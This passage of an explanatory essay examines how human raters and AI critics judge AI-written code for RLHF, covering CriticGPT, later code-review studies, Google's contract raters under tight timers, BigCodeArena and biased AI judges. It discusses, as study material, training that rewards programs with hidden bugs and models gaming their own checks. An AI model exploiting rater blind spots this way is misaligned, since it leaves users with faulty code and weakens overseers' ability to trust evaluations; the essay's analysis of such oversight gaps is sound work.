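where λ controls how much extra comments count. Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.5, and another has five comments and a score of 0.9. With λ at 0.1, the short critique wins by 1.7 to 1.4. With λ at 0.3, the long one wins by 2.4 to 2.1. A higher λ produces longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false claims.

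### Invented bugs and what people added

CriticGPT was less impressive on natural errors, the bugs that earlier raters had found. Contractors preferred its critiques of these to human ones 62.8% of the time, and to ordinary ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) attributes part of the advantage over ChatGPT to fewer nitpicks (trivial complaints) and fewer invented bugs. CriticGPT still produced far more of both than people did. In one printed example, its review of a short encryption program described at least one problem that did not exist.

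False alarms can lower the reward for correct code in RLHF. The previous section's calculation assumed that raters never see a bug where there is none. That assumption is less plausible when each rater has a list of possible faults, all stated confidently. OpenAI reported that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing reports of bugs that did not exist.

McAleese and colleagues tested people and CriticGPT together by giving contractors a review form with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. Contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited them or added their own. The combined reviews were more comprehensive than those of people alone, and other contractors preferred them 60.4% of the time on the natural errors.

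The teams invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone, but more than unaided people, and their reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. Against unaided human reviews, CriticGPT had a win rate of 62.8% and the teams 60.4%, a difference within the margin of error. The contractors seem to have helped mainly by removing bad comments, but to do this they had to recognise bad comments about code they may not have fully understood.

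### Whether the labels improved

McAleese and colleagues assumed in most of their study that finding more bugs leads to better labels, but they tested this directly in one experiment. They collected pairs of solutions to difficult competition programming problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution and could not run the code. Their accuracy dropped sharply as the problems got harder, and showing them critiques made no significant difference.

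The researchers suspect a mismatch in effort, since ChatGPT needed many attempts to solve problems this hard and the critic had only one to find the fault in each solution. They used an early critic without the search step, so a stronger one might have helped. But this was the study's only measurement of whether assisted raters chose the right program, and it covered the kind of hard task where raters most need help.

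Nobody tested the effect on a trained policy either. That would have meant running RLHF twice, once with labels from assisted raters and once with labels from unassisted raters, and comparing the code each policy wrote. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive. They warn that critics might remove some human biases while introducing new ones, and that consistent errors could harm training. For example, if every rater sees the same critic's comments, many are likely to miss the same bugs.

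The study also used short pieces of code from single files, so reviewers did not have to follow a fault across several files or find one spread over many lines. A critic that performs well on such code could do much worse on the long changes that coding agents now write.

Later work on assisting raters has had mixed results. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that raters who saw a model's verdict along with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on examples the model got wrong. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested whether people could evaluate critiques of critiques, a step McAleese and colleagues had left open. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, a small model answered 46% correctly. People reached 53% accuracy when critiquing its answers and still only 56% when critiquing critiques.

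### Automated code review since 2024

Models have become much better at judging short programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, 2025) found that, when given a description of the task, GPT-4o correctly classified 68.5% of AI-written programs and Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.9%. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on short Python and Java programs. The models accepted about 1% of the buggy programs. They rejected 3.7% of the correct ones when asked only for a verdict, and 5.9% when also asked to explain and fix any problem.

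The labels in Farrag's study had problems much like those in OpenAI's "flawless" data. Farrag replicated an earlier study, and under its scoring the models appeared to reject 20.3% of correct programs when asked for an explanation and a fix. Farrag then checked the programs against stronger tests and followed up the cases where models still rejected code labeled correct. Counterexamples exposed real defects in 79 programs that had passed the first check. Many of the models' apparent false alarms were therefore correct rejections of mislabeled programs.

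Bugs that one check has already missed are much harder to find. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had a model write short Python functions while it could see some of the tests, then kept the functions that passed those tests but failed hidden ones. A reviewing model from another company caught 10.7% of these in one reading. Eight separate readings together caught 30%, but also wrongly flagged 16% of correct programs. GPT-6 Astra caught 32.7% in four readings. These programs resemble those that the earlier calculation predicts will remain after training, because the visible bugs are gone.

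Some of those misses may not be the reviewer's fault. Of 57 faulty programs that the first three groups of models never flagged, two model raters judged that 44 depended on behaviour the task description did not specify. On a smaller set of 56 faulty programs, telling the reviewer to look for what the visible tests did not cover raised the number flagged from 10 to 25. It probably also increased false alarms, though that estimate was uncertain.

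Other studies test whole pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 changes to open-source projects in which people had found and fixed a bug. Within its first five comments, Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the change went in, but 64.2% of those that people had found later. Bugs that a human reviewer has already caught tend to be easier to find, and OpenAI's two test sets differed in a similar way. Performance also fell by up to 25.5% on a company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project.

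Yang and colleagues estimate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in the collection. The collection was built so that human reviewers had caught half of the bugs, and the estimate adds the 64.2% of the other half that the agent caught. This assumes that people using an agent would still find everything they had found without one. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study that casts doubt on this assumption. Machine-written reviews redirected expert developers' attention and led them to report more minor issues, but did not increase the number of serious issues they found or save them time.

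Results depend heavily on the model and the test. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the best systems found only about a third of known defects in real pull requests. These systems used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, which are older than Claude Opus 5, and the simplest of them saw only the changed lines. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1% of the defects, even though AI judges considered 78% of its comments useful. A rater could therefore find most of a critic's comments sensible even if none of them mentioned the most important bug.

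An older comparison suggests that OpenAI's contractors may not represent professional reviewers working on their own projects. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) examined 739 comments that people had made on 240 pull requests. ChatGPT-4 suggested about 2.4 times as many changes than the people had but identified only 10% of the issues they had raised. Those issues included design and style as well as bugs, and the test did not measure how many bugs the people missed.

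Companies that use automated reviewers usually report how developers respond to them. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 54% of the company's pull requests receive substantive review comments, up from 16%, and that developers mark fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. However, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that developers on 300 open-source projects adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of human reviewers'. More than half of the rejected AI suggestions were either wrong or unnecessary because the developer had fixed the problem another way. None of these figures measures the share of bugs that reviewers catch. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) notes that a developer can apply a suggestion or close a discussion without fixing the bug.

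In 2024 OpenAI planned to build models like CriticGPT into its rating process. But its researchers Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for practical deployment. Their new AI reviewer can search a whole project and run its code. It is designed to let some bugs through to avoid false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

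For training, Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite balance. OpenAI uses automatic checks that catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerates more false alarms, since no developer has to read them. The checks can also use extra information about the task, which removes the need to guess what the programmer wanted. They grade the code directly, and no contractor has to decide whether a comment is right before it affects the reward. Over-optimisation is still a risk, and Trębacz and colleagues say they have no clean, direct way to measure whether a model is gaming its own checks.

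## Google's contract raters: timers and tasks outside their expertise

OpenAI's contractors could decline tasks and spent about fifty minutes on each review, but they still missed many bugs. Google's contract raters describe time limits of a few minutes, and in December 2024 some of them reportedly lost the option to skip coding questions when they couldn't program. Nobody has published a measurement of their accuracy. The evidence comes from workers, internal instructions that journalists have seen, and a union survey, so it is stronger evidence of working conditions than of rating mistakes.

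### The rule against skipping

Google buys this work from other companies, including GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. In early 2025, GlobalLogic managed about 1,800 people who did rating, labelling and training work for Google's AI products, according to a union complaint covered by Fortune (2025). *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) profiles Ricardo Levario, who left a job in elementary schools and became one of GlobalLogic's first 25 "super raters" in 2023. Super raters usually have a master's degree or a doctorate. Levario graded and rewrote AI answers and drafted instructions for training Google's products.

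Raters were already complaining about speed in 2023, when Google's chatbot was called Bard. Bloomberg reported that year that raters at two other contractors, Appen and Accenture, sometimes had as little as three minutes to judge an answer. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, Google's guidelines let them grade some answers from what they knew or a quick web search, and included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". One training example was about the dose of a blood pressure drug.

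In 2024 Mariangela Mihai, an anthropologist who had worked on Gemini, said that she and a team of four handled 12,000 queries in four days. If four people split them equally over eight-hour days, they averaged less than 40 seconds per query. Some queries may have needed only a glance, but in The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google’s AI bot*, her former colleagues also describe a heavy load, including close to a thousand tasks a day.

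Under GlobalLogic's guidelines, raters were supposed to skip tasks that required critical expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that Google had ended this. Raters now had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note saying that they did not know the field, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a consent form. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to give the task to someone better.

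Google replied that raters also judge style and format, so a person who cannot check an answer's content may still give useful feedback. This is reasonable if the rating form has separate scores for each quality and the rater can leave correctness blank. It works less well if the rater has to give one overall preference. Suppose half of the raters can program, and these programmers find a certain kind of bug 40% of the time. As in the earlier calculation, raters who miss the bug choose the correct program 35% of the time. If only programmers rate code, the correct program wins 61% of comparisons. If half of the comparisons go to non-programmers who never find the bug, the correct program wins 35% of those and 48% overall, and a reward model trained on the labels would score the buggy program higher.

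Developers could prevent this by using the notes to discard the labels of raters who admitted they did not know the field. Google did not say in its statement what happens to the notes.

Ghafouri and colleagues cite sixty years of research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, often making up an answer on the spot from cues in the question. They write about value judgements, but a rater who can't read code and has to choose between two programs is in much the same position, and formatting is the easiest cue to use. Letting raters skip tasks only partly helps, because people don't always know when they lack the knowledge for a task. OpenAI's contractors rarely declined tasks for being outside their expertise, even when they lacked the knowledge needed.

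### What a rater can check before the timer ends

In September 2025 the Guardian described a Google rater whose time limit for reading, fact-checking and rating about 500 words had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. Raters with no special training had to verify answers about architecture, astrophysics and medicine, and one felt pressure to work faster on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Tangermann summarises the investigation in *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army*.

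Other limits were shorter. A contract worker on Google projects said she checked facts all day with five minutes per task, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Alphabet Workers Union (part of the Communications Workers of America) and the advocacy group TechEquity. Her limit falls between the 3 and 10 minutes that Wen and colleagues allowed people in their experiment.

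A study of short stories gives some idea of how long reading and rating take without fact-checking. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators read pairs of roughly 500-word stories and scored them on six qualities. The median time per pair ranged from 108 seconds for the fastest annotator to 418 for the slowest, or about one to three and a half minutes per story. At that pace, a rater with 15 minutes for a 500-word answer has more than eleven left to check facts, while a rater with five minutes has one and a half to four. If the answer makes ten claims and each takes a minute to look up, only the 15-minute limit is long enough.

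Code takes longer. Suppose a rater has to compare two 40-line programs. At three seconds a line, reading both takes four minutes. If reading the request takes a minute, and choosing and explaining a grade takes another, the rater needs six minutes without running either program, which exceeds a five-minute limit. A 15-minute limit leaves nine minutes for testing, enough to try four inputs on each program if each test takes a minute to write and run.

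Four tests would catch a program that crashes on ordinary input, but probably not the bug in the `/safedir` program from the previous section, unless the rater thought to try a directory with a similar name among the four. A short timer therefore mostly makes raters miss bugs that take thought to find, the same bugs that training tends to leave behind.

One reasonable argument for short time limits is that they produce more labels for the same money. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that label quality matters but that a larger quantity is still generally better. Cutting a limit from 15 minutes to five can triple the number of labels. If haste only adds random errors, tripling the labels makes up for them as long as no more than about 21% of labels are flipped, because it reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$. But if haste lowers the detection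 rate from 40% to 20%, the correct program loses most comparisons, and more labels make the wrong ranking look more certain.

### What the union survey found

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 contractors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, and their median pay was $15 an hour. Some rated chatbot answers, and others rated search results, moderated content or wrote text, so the figures are not specific to RLHF or Google.

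Sixty-nine percent of respondents had to meet "average estimated times" for tasks, and more than half of this group said the times were often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason at least once in a while, and 33% did so frequently every week. Raters who can skip a task can avoid labeling it carelessly, so the timer does less harm where skipping is still allowed.

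The report's summary says 87% of respondents regularly received tasks they were not adequately trained for. That figure seems to count everyone except the 13% who answered "never", including people who got such tasks about once a month. A stricter count is the 46% who said it happened several times a week or more. Only 15% called their training highly effective. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas described a target of 97% accuracy and instructions that did not cover the range of answers raters saw each day.

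Raters working outside their field can flag errors that aren't there as well as miss real ones. One worker, while making a different point, gave the example of a model that had written that ginkgo could control tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder caused by some psychiatric drugs. The worker called this completely false. In its 2013 treatment guideline, however, the American Academy of Neurology concluded that ginkgo extract probably does improve the condition. The model may have overstated the benefit, but a rater who labelled the claim an invention would have penalised an answer that was partly true.

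Participation in the survey was voluntary, and the questionnaire, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, stated that the results would support worker organisations. The union tested the questions on its own members, then spread the survey on social media and through worker networks. People with complaints were probably more likely to respond, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for all American data workers. The accounts of tight timers are more convincing because they come from several contractors and resemble what Bloomberg reported two years earlier. Still, a worker's opinion that five minutes is too short for accuracy does not show how accurate the work was.

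### How pay and scoring discourage finding errors

Some raters lose money by being careful. A Telus worker gave the example of a three-hour video with a five-minute limit. A rater who spends ten minutes on it is paid for five, which cuts the $14 an hour that other Telus workers reported to $7. On Outlier, another platform for this work, a former worker said that some tasks expired when the timer ran out and paid nothing. A rater who notices a suspicious line near the end of such a task risks the whole payment by investigating it.

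Unpaid hours add to the pressure. In the union survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, who were unpaid for 7.8 of the 22.7 hours they spent on the platform each week.

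Accuracy targets should have the opposite effect, but that depends on who decides what counts as accurate. Suppose a company scores each rater against the majority of three colleagues, and one rater finds a bug that the other three miss. If each of those three then chooses the correct program only 35% of the time, there is a 72% chance that their majority picks the buggy one and the rater who found the bug loses points. A rater who chose the better-looking program would usually agree with the majority.

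A supervisor's check has the same problem if the supervisor knows less than the rater. A former Outlier worker with business expertise said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their work. When workers appealed, managers often advised them to do more tasks to raise their average instead of handling the appeal.

The usual remedy is to mix in "golden questions", to which the company already knows the answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) explains that other checks are difficult for preference labels because annotators legitimately differ, so there is often no true label to compare with, and because the effect of label quality on the finished model is unclear. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) also makes the point about missing true labels. Code is easier to check because a company can insert a known bug, as OpenAI did, and see who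 finds it. But the questions have to be as hard as the real work. One Telus worker said that his employer tested raters weekly but trained them only on simple cases.

Fear of losing the job strengthens these incentives. In the union survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, usually without pay, and only 14% found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. Fraizer reports that some people at GlobalLogic learned they had been laid off when their login stopped working. In early 2025 the company banned the use of its social channels during working hours, and it later stopped content moderators from asking each other too many questions. Such rules give raters fewer chances to show each other the errors they find.

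*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that working conditions may change how the same rater judges from one session to the next, and that the shift may persist in the reward model. If a new timer or a round of layoffs affects a whole team at once, their errors may be biased in the same direction. Nobody has tested this hypothesis on Google's raters.

There is some experimental evidence that working conditions affect accuracy. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) reports an experiment in which 307 people labelled images using either clear rules or looser standards. Some received only the base pay of £4.50, and others could also earn £3 for high accuracy. Those with clear rules were 14% more accurate than those with standards, and the group with both rules and the bonus did best, at 86.7%. The experiment didn't vary the time allowed, and labelling images is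 much simpler than reviewing programs. The bonus also depended on each image having a correct answer.

### Google's reply

Google told Engadget that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. It told the Guardian much the same in 2025. If this is correct, the ratings are not used as preference labels for Gemini, so the case is not an example of rater error entering a reward model. None of the published reports shows that a GlobalLogic rating was used to train Gemini.

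Ratings used only to measure a model can still influence which version Google approves. Suppose Google asks raters to compare two versions of Gemini, one of which writes more programs with hidden bugs. If the raters cannot find those bugs, the versions will look equally good, or the worse one will win because its answers are better presented. Choosing between a few finished models exploits raters' mistakes much less than reinforcement learning does, because reinforcement learning rewards every answer that takes advantage of a blind spot. But Google could still approve a model with faults that the ratings didn't cause.

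The statement also covers only ratings, but Levario and his colleagues rewrote answers and drafted training instructions too, and a rewritten answer can be used to train a model directly. Google pointed Engadget to a new benchmark, FACTS Grounding, as another check on accuracy. It tests whether an answer is faithful to the material supplied with the question, which is useful for summaries but does not show whether a program works.

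### Asking Gemini to check Gemini

Short time limits also give raters a reason to rely on a chatbot. Andrew Lauzon, a super rater who lost his job at GlobalLogic in August 2025, said raters who did not know something were told to "just ask Gemini" and finish in five minutes, because the company wanted as many data points as possible. AWU-CWA and TechEquity repeat his account and warn of model collapse, a decline in quality that can result from training on AI-written text. Asking Gemini can also make the ratings themselves wrong. If Gemini writes a faulty answer because of an error in what it learned about a programming library, it may repeat that error when a rater asks it to check the answer.

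By late 2026, a model's verdict may still be better than a hurried human reading. The recent models that Farrag tested rarely accepted a buggy program, although the programs were short and the models judged code they had not written. But when a rater copies a model's verdict, the developer pays human rates for an AI label, and will be too confident in it if they count it as an independent human check. How often raters do this is unknown. Lauzon's is a single account, and it concerns an instruction from a superior, while raters who use a chatbot secretly have good reason not to mention it in a survey.

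More than 200 raters lost their work on Google projects in August 2025. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) cites a Wired report that internal documents suggested GlobalLogic was training an AI system that could replace the raters.

### Better-paid experts

By 2026 much of the demand had moved to professionals. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar workers to teach their jobs to AI models. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), these workers include laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees and people who do the work after a full-time job.

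Some AI training jobs advertise much higher pay. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares advertised rates for jobs open to US residents. On December 4, 2026, the platforms' median rates for law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 to $300 an hour. These are offers on public job boards, so they do not show how many hours of work people get.

The work has changed too. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 Chinese-language feature from 凤凰网, attributes this to chatbots trained on the older ratings, which had become good at sounding clever but were not reliable enough to be useful. Programming could be checked automatically, but in other fields AI companies responded by paying experts to write rubrics.

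One of the people in the feature is Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist and marketing writer who found work through Mercor, a company that supplies training data. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions, ideal answers and rubrics, which are long lists of grading criteria. Each task took hours rather than five minutes, and other workers reviewed the results. But a mistake in a rubric can do more damage than a bad preference label, because a missing criterion that matters affects every answer graded with that rubric instead of a single comparison.

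Expertise also helps only if raters get tasks in their field. A worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that recruiters had looked for specialists in particular areas of biology, but people with and without advanced degrees ended up doing the same work. Pay can also differ for the same work. Goreja reports that GlobalLogic's own super raters earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through subcontractors earned $18 to $22.

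GlobalLogic's raters would recognize Katya's working conditions. She had to install monitoring software on her computer, and managers referred to the company buying the data only as "the client" and did not explain what the project was for. Not knowing the purpose makes it harder to write good criteria, since the right standard depends on who will use the answers. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. On a Sunday evening, it offered her another job rating chatbot conversations, with an introductory video call in 45 minutes. She accepted because she feared this work would disappear too, and rated conversations until she was too tired to continue.

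## Comparing two programs with and without running them

Raters on a short timer have little chance to run the code they are judging, but a website can run it for them. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public site of the same name that runs two AI-written programs side by side and asks the user which is better. The site opened in February 2025 and collected 14,123 conversations about code in five months.

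### How BigCodeArena works

A user types a request, such as a travel website or a simulation of bouncing particles, and two unnamed AI models answer it. The site finds the code in each answer, installs any libraries it needs and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can do no damage. Both results appear together, so that a faster model has no advantage. Users can click and type in a web page or game, and for other programs they see the output and any error messages. They can also edit the code, run it again and ask for changes. They then vote for one program, a tie or "both bad", and only afterwards see which models they were comparing.

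Zhuo and colleagues advertised the site in open-source communities and offered users free access to the models instead of pay. The users came from more than 500 internet addresses. Fifteen volunteers with programming experience also contributed, and were told to vary their requests and continue each conversation for at least two turns. Twelve of them had at least three years' experience with Python. The paper credits 15 of its authors with annotating data, so the volunteers were probably those authors.

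The researchers excluded conversations that had fewer than two turns or in which no code ran. This left 4,731 votes, about a third of the original conversations. Nearly two-thirds of requests were for websites, games, diagrams or creative projects, which users can judge largely by what appears on screen.

### What running a program reveals

Zhuo and colleagues argue that people often misjudge whether code is correct when they only read it, and cite studies going back to 1990. In their main example, two models each wrote a photo gallery that had to adapt to different screen sizes. The code for both looked reasonable, but only one produced a working, attractive grid of pictures. Someone who runs a program can see a blank page or a button that does nothing within seconds, but finding the same fault by reading the code can take a long time.

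But most users did not test for long. In 5,557 recorded sessions with web pages, games and similar programs, 72% of users stopped within 30 seconds and only 5.5% continued for more than two minutes. Sessions with React, a popular toolkit for building web pages, averaged 12 key presses and six clicks. One user who had asked for an event planner filled in the form with a placeholder event to see if it worked, then called the page boring and asked for more emojis and brighter colours. Such testing shows whether the main feature works, but would rarely reveal a bug that appears only with unusual input.

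In the earlier calculation, the correct program won 48% of comparisons when raters found 20% of bugs. Suppose the raters now run both programs, and half of the bugs show up in ordinary use. If raters find 95% of those bugs and still find 20% of the rest, the correct program wins 72% of comparisons overall. It wins 97% against programs with visible bugs but still only 48% against programs with hidden ones. Despite the higher average, a reward model that can tell the two kinds of bug apart will still favour programs with hidden bugs over correct ones.

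Running a program also gives raters more to be impressed by. A smooth animation can attract votes just as tidy formatting can, and a rater may stop looking for bugs after the first successful run.

### Whether the votes are correct

To check the votes, Zhuo and colleagues gave 470 randomly chosen conversations to two programmers with more than five years' experience. The programmers did not see the original votes. They had to run all the code, try out the results and choose within ten minutes. One agreed with the original vote 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, and they agreed with each other 83.2% of the time.

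Some agreement happens by luck, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.61 for the first programmer and 0.72 for the second, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time.

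This is good agreement for human feedback, and higher than the 63% to 77% in the three RLHF projects mentioned earlier, though the tasks were different. It does not show how accurate the votes were, because nobody checked them against an answer key or a full set of tests. If the voter and both programmers try the same ordinary inputs and miss the same bug, they will all agree on the wrong program.

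Zhuo and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to how people used the programs. Often both programs ran but handled inputs or error messages differently, so each person's verdict depended on what they had tried. In some of these cases, one person may have triggered a real fault that the other never saw, so the disagreements may contain useful information about correctness.

The study also does not show how much running code improves human judgement, since both the voters and the programmers who checked them could run the code. Zhuo and colleagues compared judgements with and without execution only for AI judges.

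### Legitimate differences of taste

Two people can run the same two programs, find no fault in either and still disagree about which is better. To measure such preferences, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, assembled 2,944 pairs of Python programs that solved the same problem. The programs in each pair differed mainly in one respect: the number of comments, the extent to which the code was split into small functions, the time and memory needed, or readability. Three people rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second). They came from a group of 73 raters with computer science degrees and software engineering backgrounds.

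Two experts rating the same pair of programs differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with 1.94 if they had chosen numbers from 0 to 5 at random. For pairs that differed in comments, the average difference was 1.93, so one expert's rating barely helped predict another's. More time or training would not make these labels more correct, because the disagreements are not mistakes.

The programs may be less reliable than Mokhova and colleagues intended. In the pairs about comments and small functions, an AI model had rewritten an existing program. When the researchers ran both versions, the outputs differed in about 14% of pairs. They attributed this to random test values and minor formatting differences, and kept all the pairs.

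One printed example is a function that returns a chosen item in the Fibonacci sequence. It crashes if the user asks for item 0, because it calls itself with −1 and −2, each call prints "Incorrect input" and returns nothing, and Python can't add the two results. One expert strongly preferred the version with many comments, and two preferred the one with few. Comments don't affect the bug, so this is still a disagreement about taste, but the experts couldn't use the rating scale to report that the function was broken.

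A harmless preference can also cause harm once a reward model has learned it. Suppose raters choose the better-commented program 65% of the time when both programs are correct. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, good comments then add 0.62 to the reward. Suppose also that a subtle bug subtracts only 0.4, because raters often miss it. If the reward model adds these effects, a well-commented program with the bug will score 0.22 higher than a plain program without it. This can happen even if no rater would knowingly choose the faulty program.

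Developers could reduce the problem by asking raters separately whether each program works and which one's style they prefer, then using the style preferences only when both programs work. BigCodeArena lets voters judge correctness, efficiency, maintainability and other qualities separately, but these extra ratings are optional.

What people want from code also depends on the task. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) compared developers' choices with those of 13 AI judges in three settings: completing code in an editor, answering requests in a chat, and editing existing code. They used about 500 choices from each setting. A language model scored each pair of options on criteria such as clarity and error handling, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate how strongly each criterion was linked to the developers' and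 the judges' choices.

In code completion, the judges gave more weight than developers to whether the code fitted the task logically, and less to whether it was clear and explicit. In chats, the judges favoured longer explanations, while developers favoured shorter ones with more detail specific to their problem. The study recorded which program developers chose but didn't establish whether it was correct, so the code completion result doesn't show that developers care too little about whether code works. They may have preferred clearer code or failed to notice a bug.

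Some raters may choose a program without comparing it with the other. For code completions, Mittal and colleagues kept only cases where the developer had accepted the second of two suggestions, because people may accept the first without looking at the second. A hurried rater could do the same, and the label would then depend more on the order of the programs than on taste or correctness.

### AI judges that run code

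AI judges that cannot run the code can make worse mistakes than people. Findeis and colleagues found that such judges chose the correct solution to a difficult problem only 26% to 42% of the time.

The researchers then gave the judges a tool that could run each solution, write extra tests for it and report a conclusion. Each judge read both reports before choosing. With the tool, a judge based on GPT-3.5 improved from 31% to 71%, and one based on the stronger GPT-4o improved from 38% to 72%. Being able to run the code therefore mattered much more than which model was judging.

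Even so, the judges chose the wrong program in more than a quarter of pairs. They may have started with a bias towards the style of GPT-4, which wrote all the wrong solutions, and this could have made the improvement unusually large. On a set of simpler coding problems, GPT-4-class judges were right more than 97% of the time without the tools, and adding them reduced accuracy by up to 9%. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the execution step may have added noise.

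These judges are now several generations old. The 2026 models in Farrag's study accepted only about 1% of buggy short programs, so 26% to 42% no longer reflects how well AI judges assess short code.

Zhuo and colleagues tested a different skill, predicting how people would vote. They gave 15 AI models the code from BigCodeArena, first alone and then with the programs' output, error messages and screenshots. Thirteen models became more accurate with the extra material. GPT-4o improved from 54.6% to 63.8%, and the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, from 58.7% to 66.2%. One model fell from 57.3% to 46.8%, which suggests it handled the extra material badly. The models' screenshots showed only how each program first appeared, while the voters could interact with the programs.

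People disagree about taste, so a judge cannot be expected to predict every vote. Using only 30 examples per setting, Mittal and colleagues found that a majority of human annotators matched the original developer's choice between 67% and 83% of the time. The best AI judges matched it 56% to 68% of the time, counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the programs.

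Many verdicts changed when Mokhova and colleagues swapped the order of the options. GPT-5 mini chose the same option both times in 63% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 35%. Asking the judge twice and discarding inconsistent verdicts removes much of this error, but it requires twice as many judgments and leaves some pairs without a label. It also doesn't catch bugs that the judge misses both times.

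### People who correct a machine's suggestions

A machine can also save raters' time by suggesting a label for a person to correct. This goes further than the written critiques that OpenAI gave its contractors, because the machine supplies the answer as well as the reasons for doubt. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on 2,784 people, though their task was checking figures in company reports. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, along with a figure supposedly extracted by AI, and had to decide whether the figure was right. The researchers prepared the suggestions themselves and had expert answers to check them against.

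The experiment randomly varied three conditions. Some participants who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one, while others only had to mark it as wrong. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus on top of their £1.95 pay if they finished in the top 10% for accuracy. Beck and colleagues then measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

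People who had to enter the correct figure made fewer corrections than people who only had to mark errors. They accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers accounted for other differences between participants. The extra effort therefore changed the kind of mistakes people made but did not make them less accurate overall.

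Overall accuracy can be misleading if developers most want to avoid approving bugs. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 out of 100 programs contain a bug. Reviewers who only have to click "wrong" to reject a program approve three of the buggy programs and reject 18 correct ones, so their accuracy is 79%. Reviewers who must also fix whatever they reject approve five buggy programs but reject only nine correct ones, so their accuracy is higher, at 86%, even though they approve more bugs.

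Code review often has the same imbalance, because approving a program takes one click while rejecting it means explaining what is wrong. Beck and colleagues suggest giving the two jobs to different people, so that rejecting a suggestion does not create more work for the person judging it. For code, one person could flag a suspicious passage and another could confirm and describe the bug.

The type of error mattered much more than the bonus or the quality of the first three suggestions, neither of which made a clear difference. Participants caught 82% of spelling and digit errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the rules about which emissions counted, even though the rules were on the screen. A comparable bug in code would let the program run without crashing but make it calculate the wrong thing.

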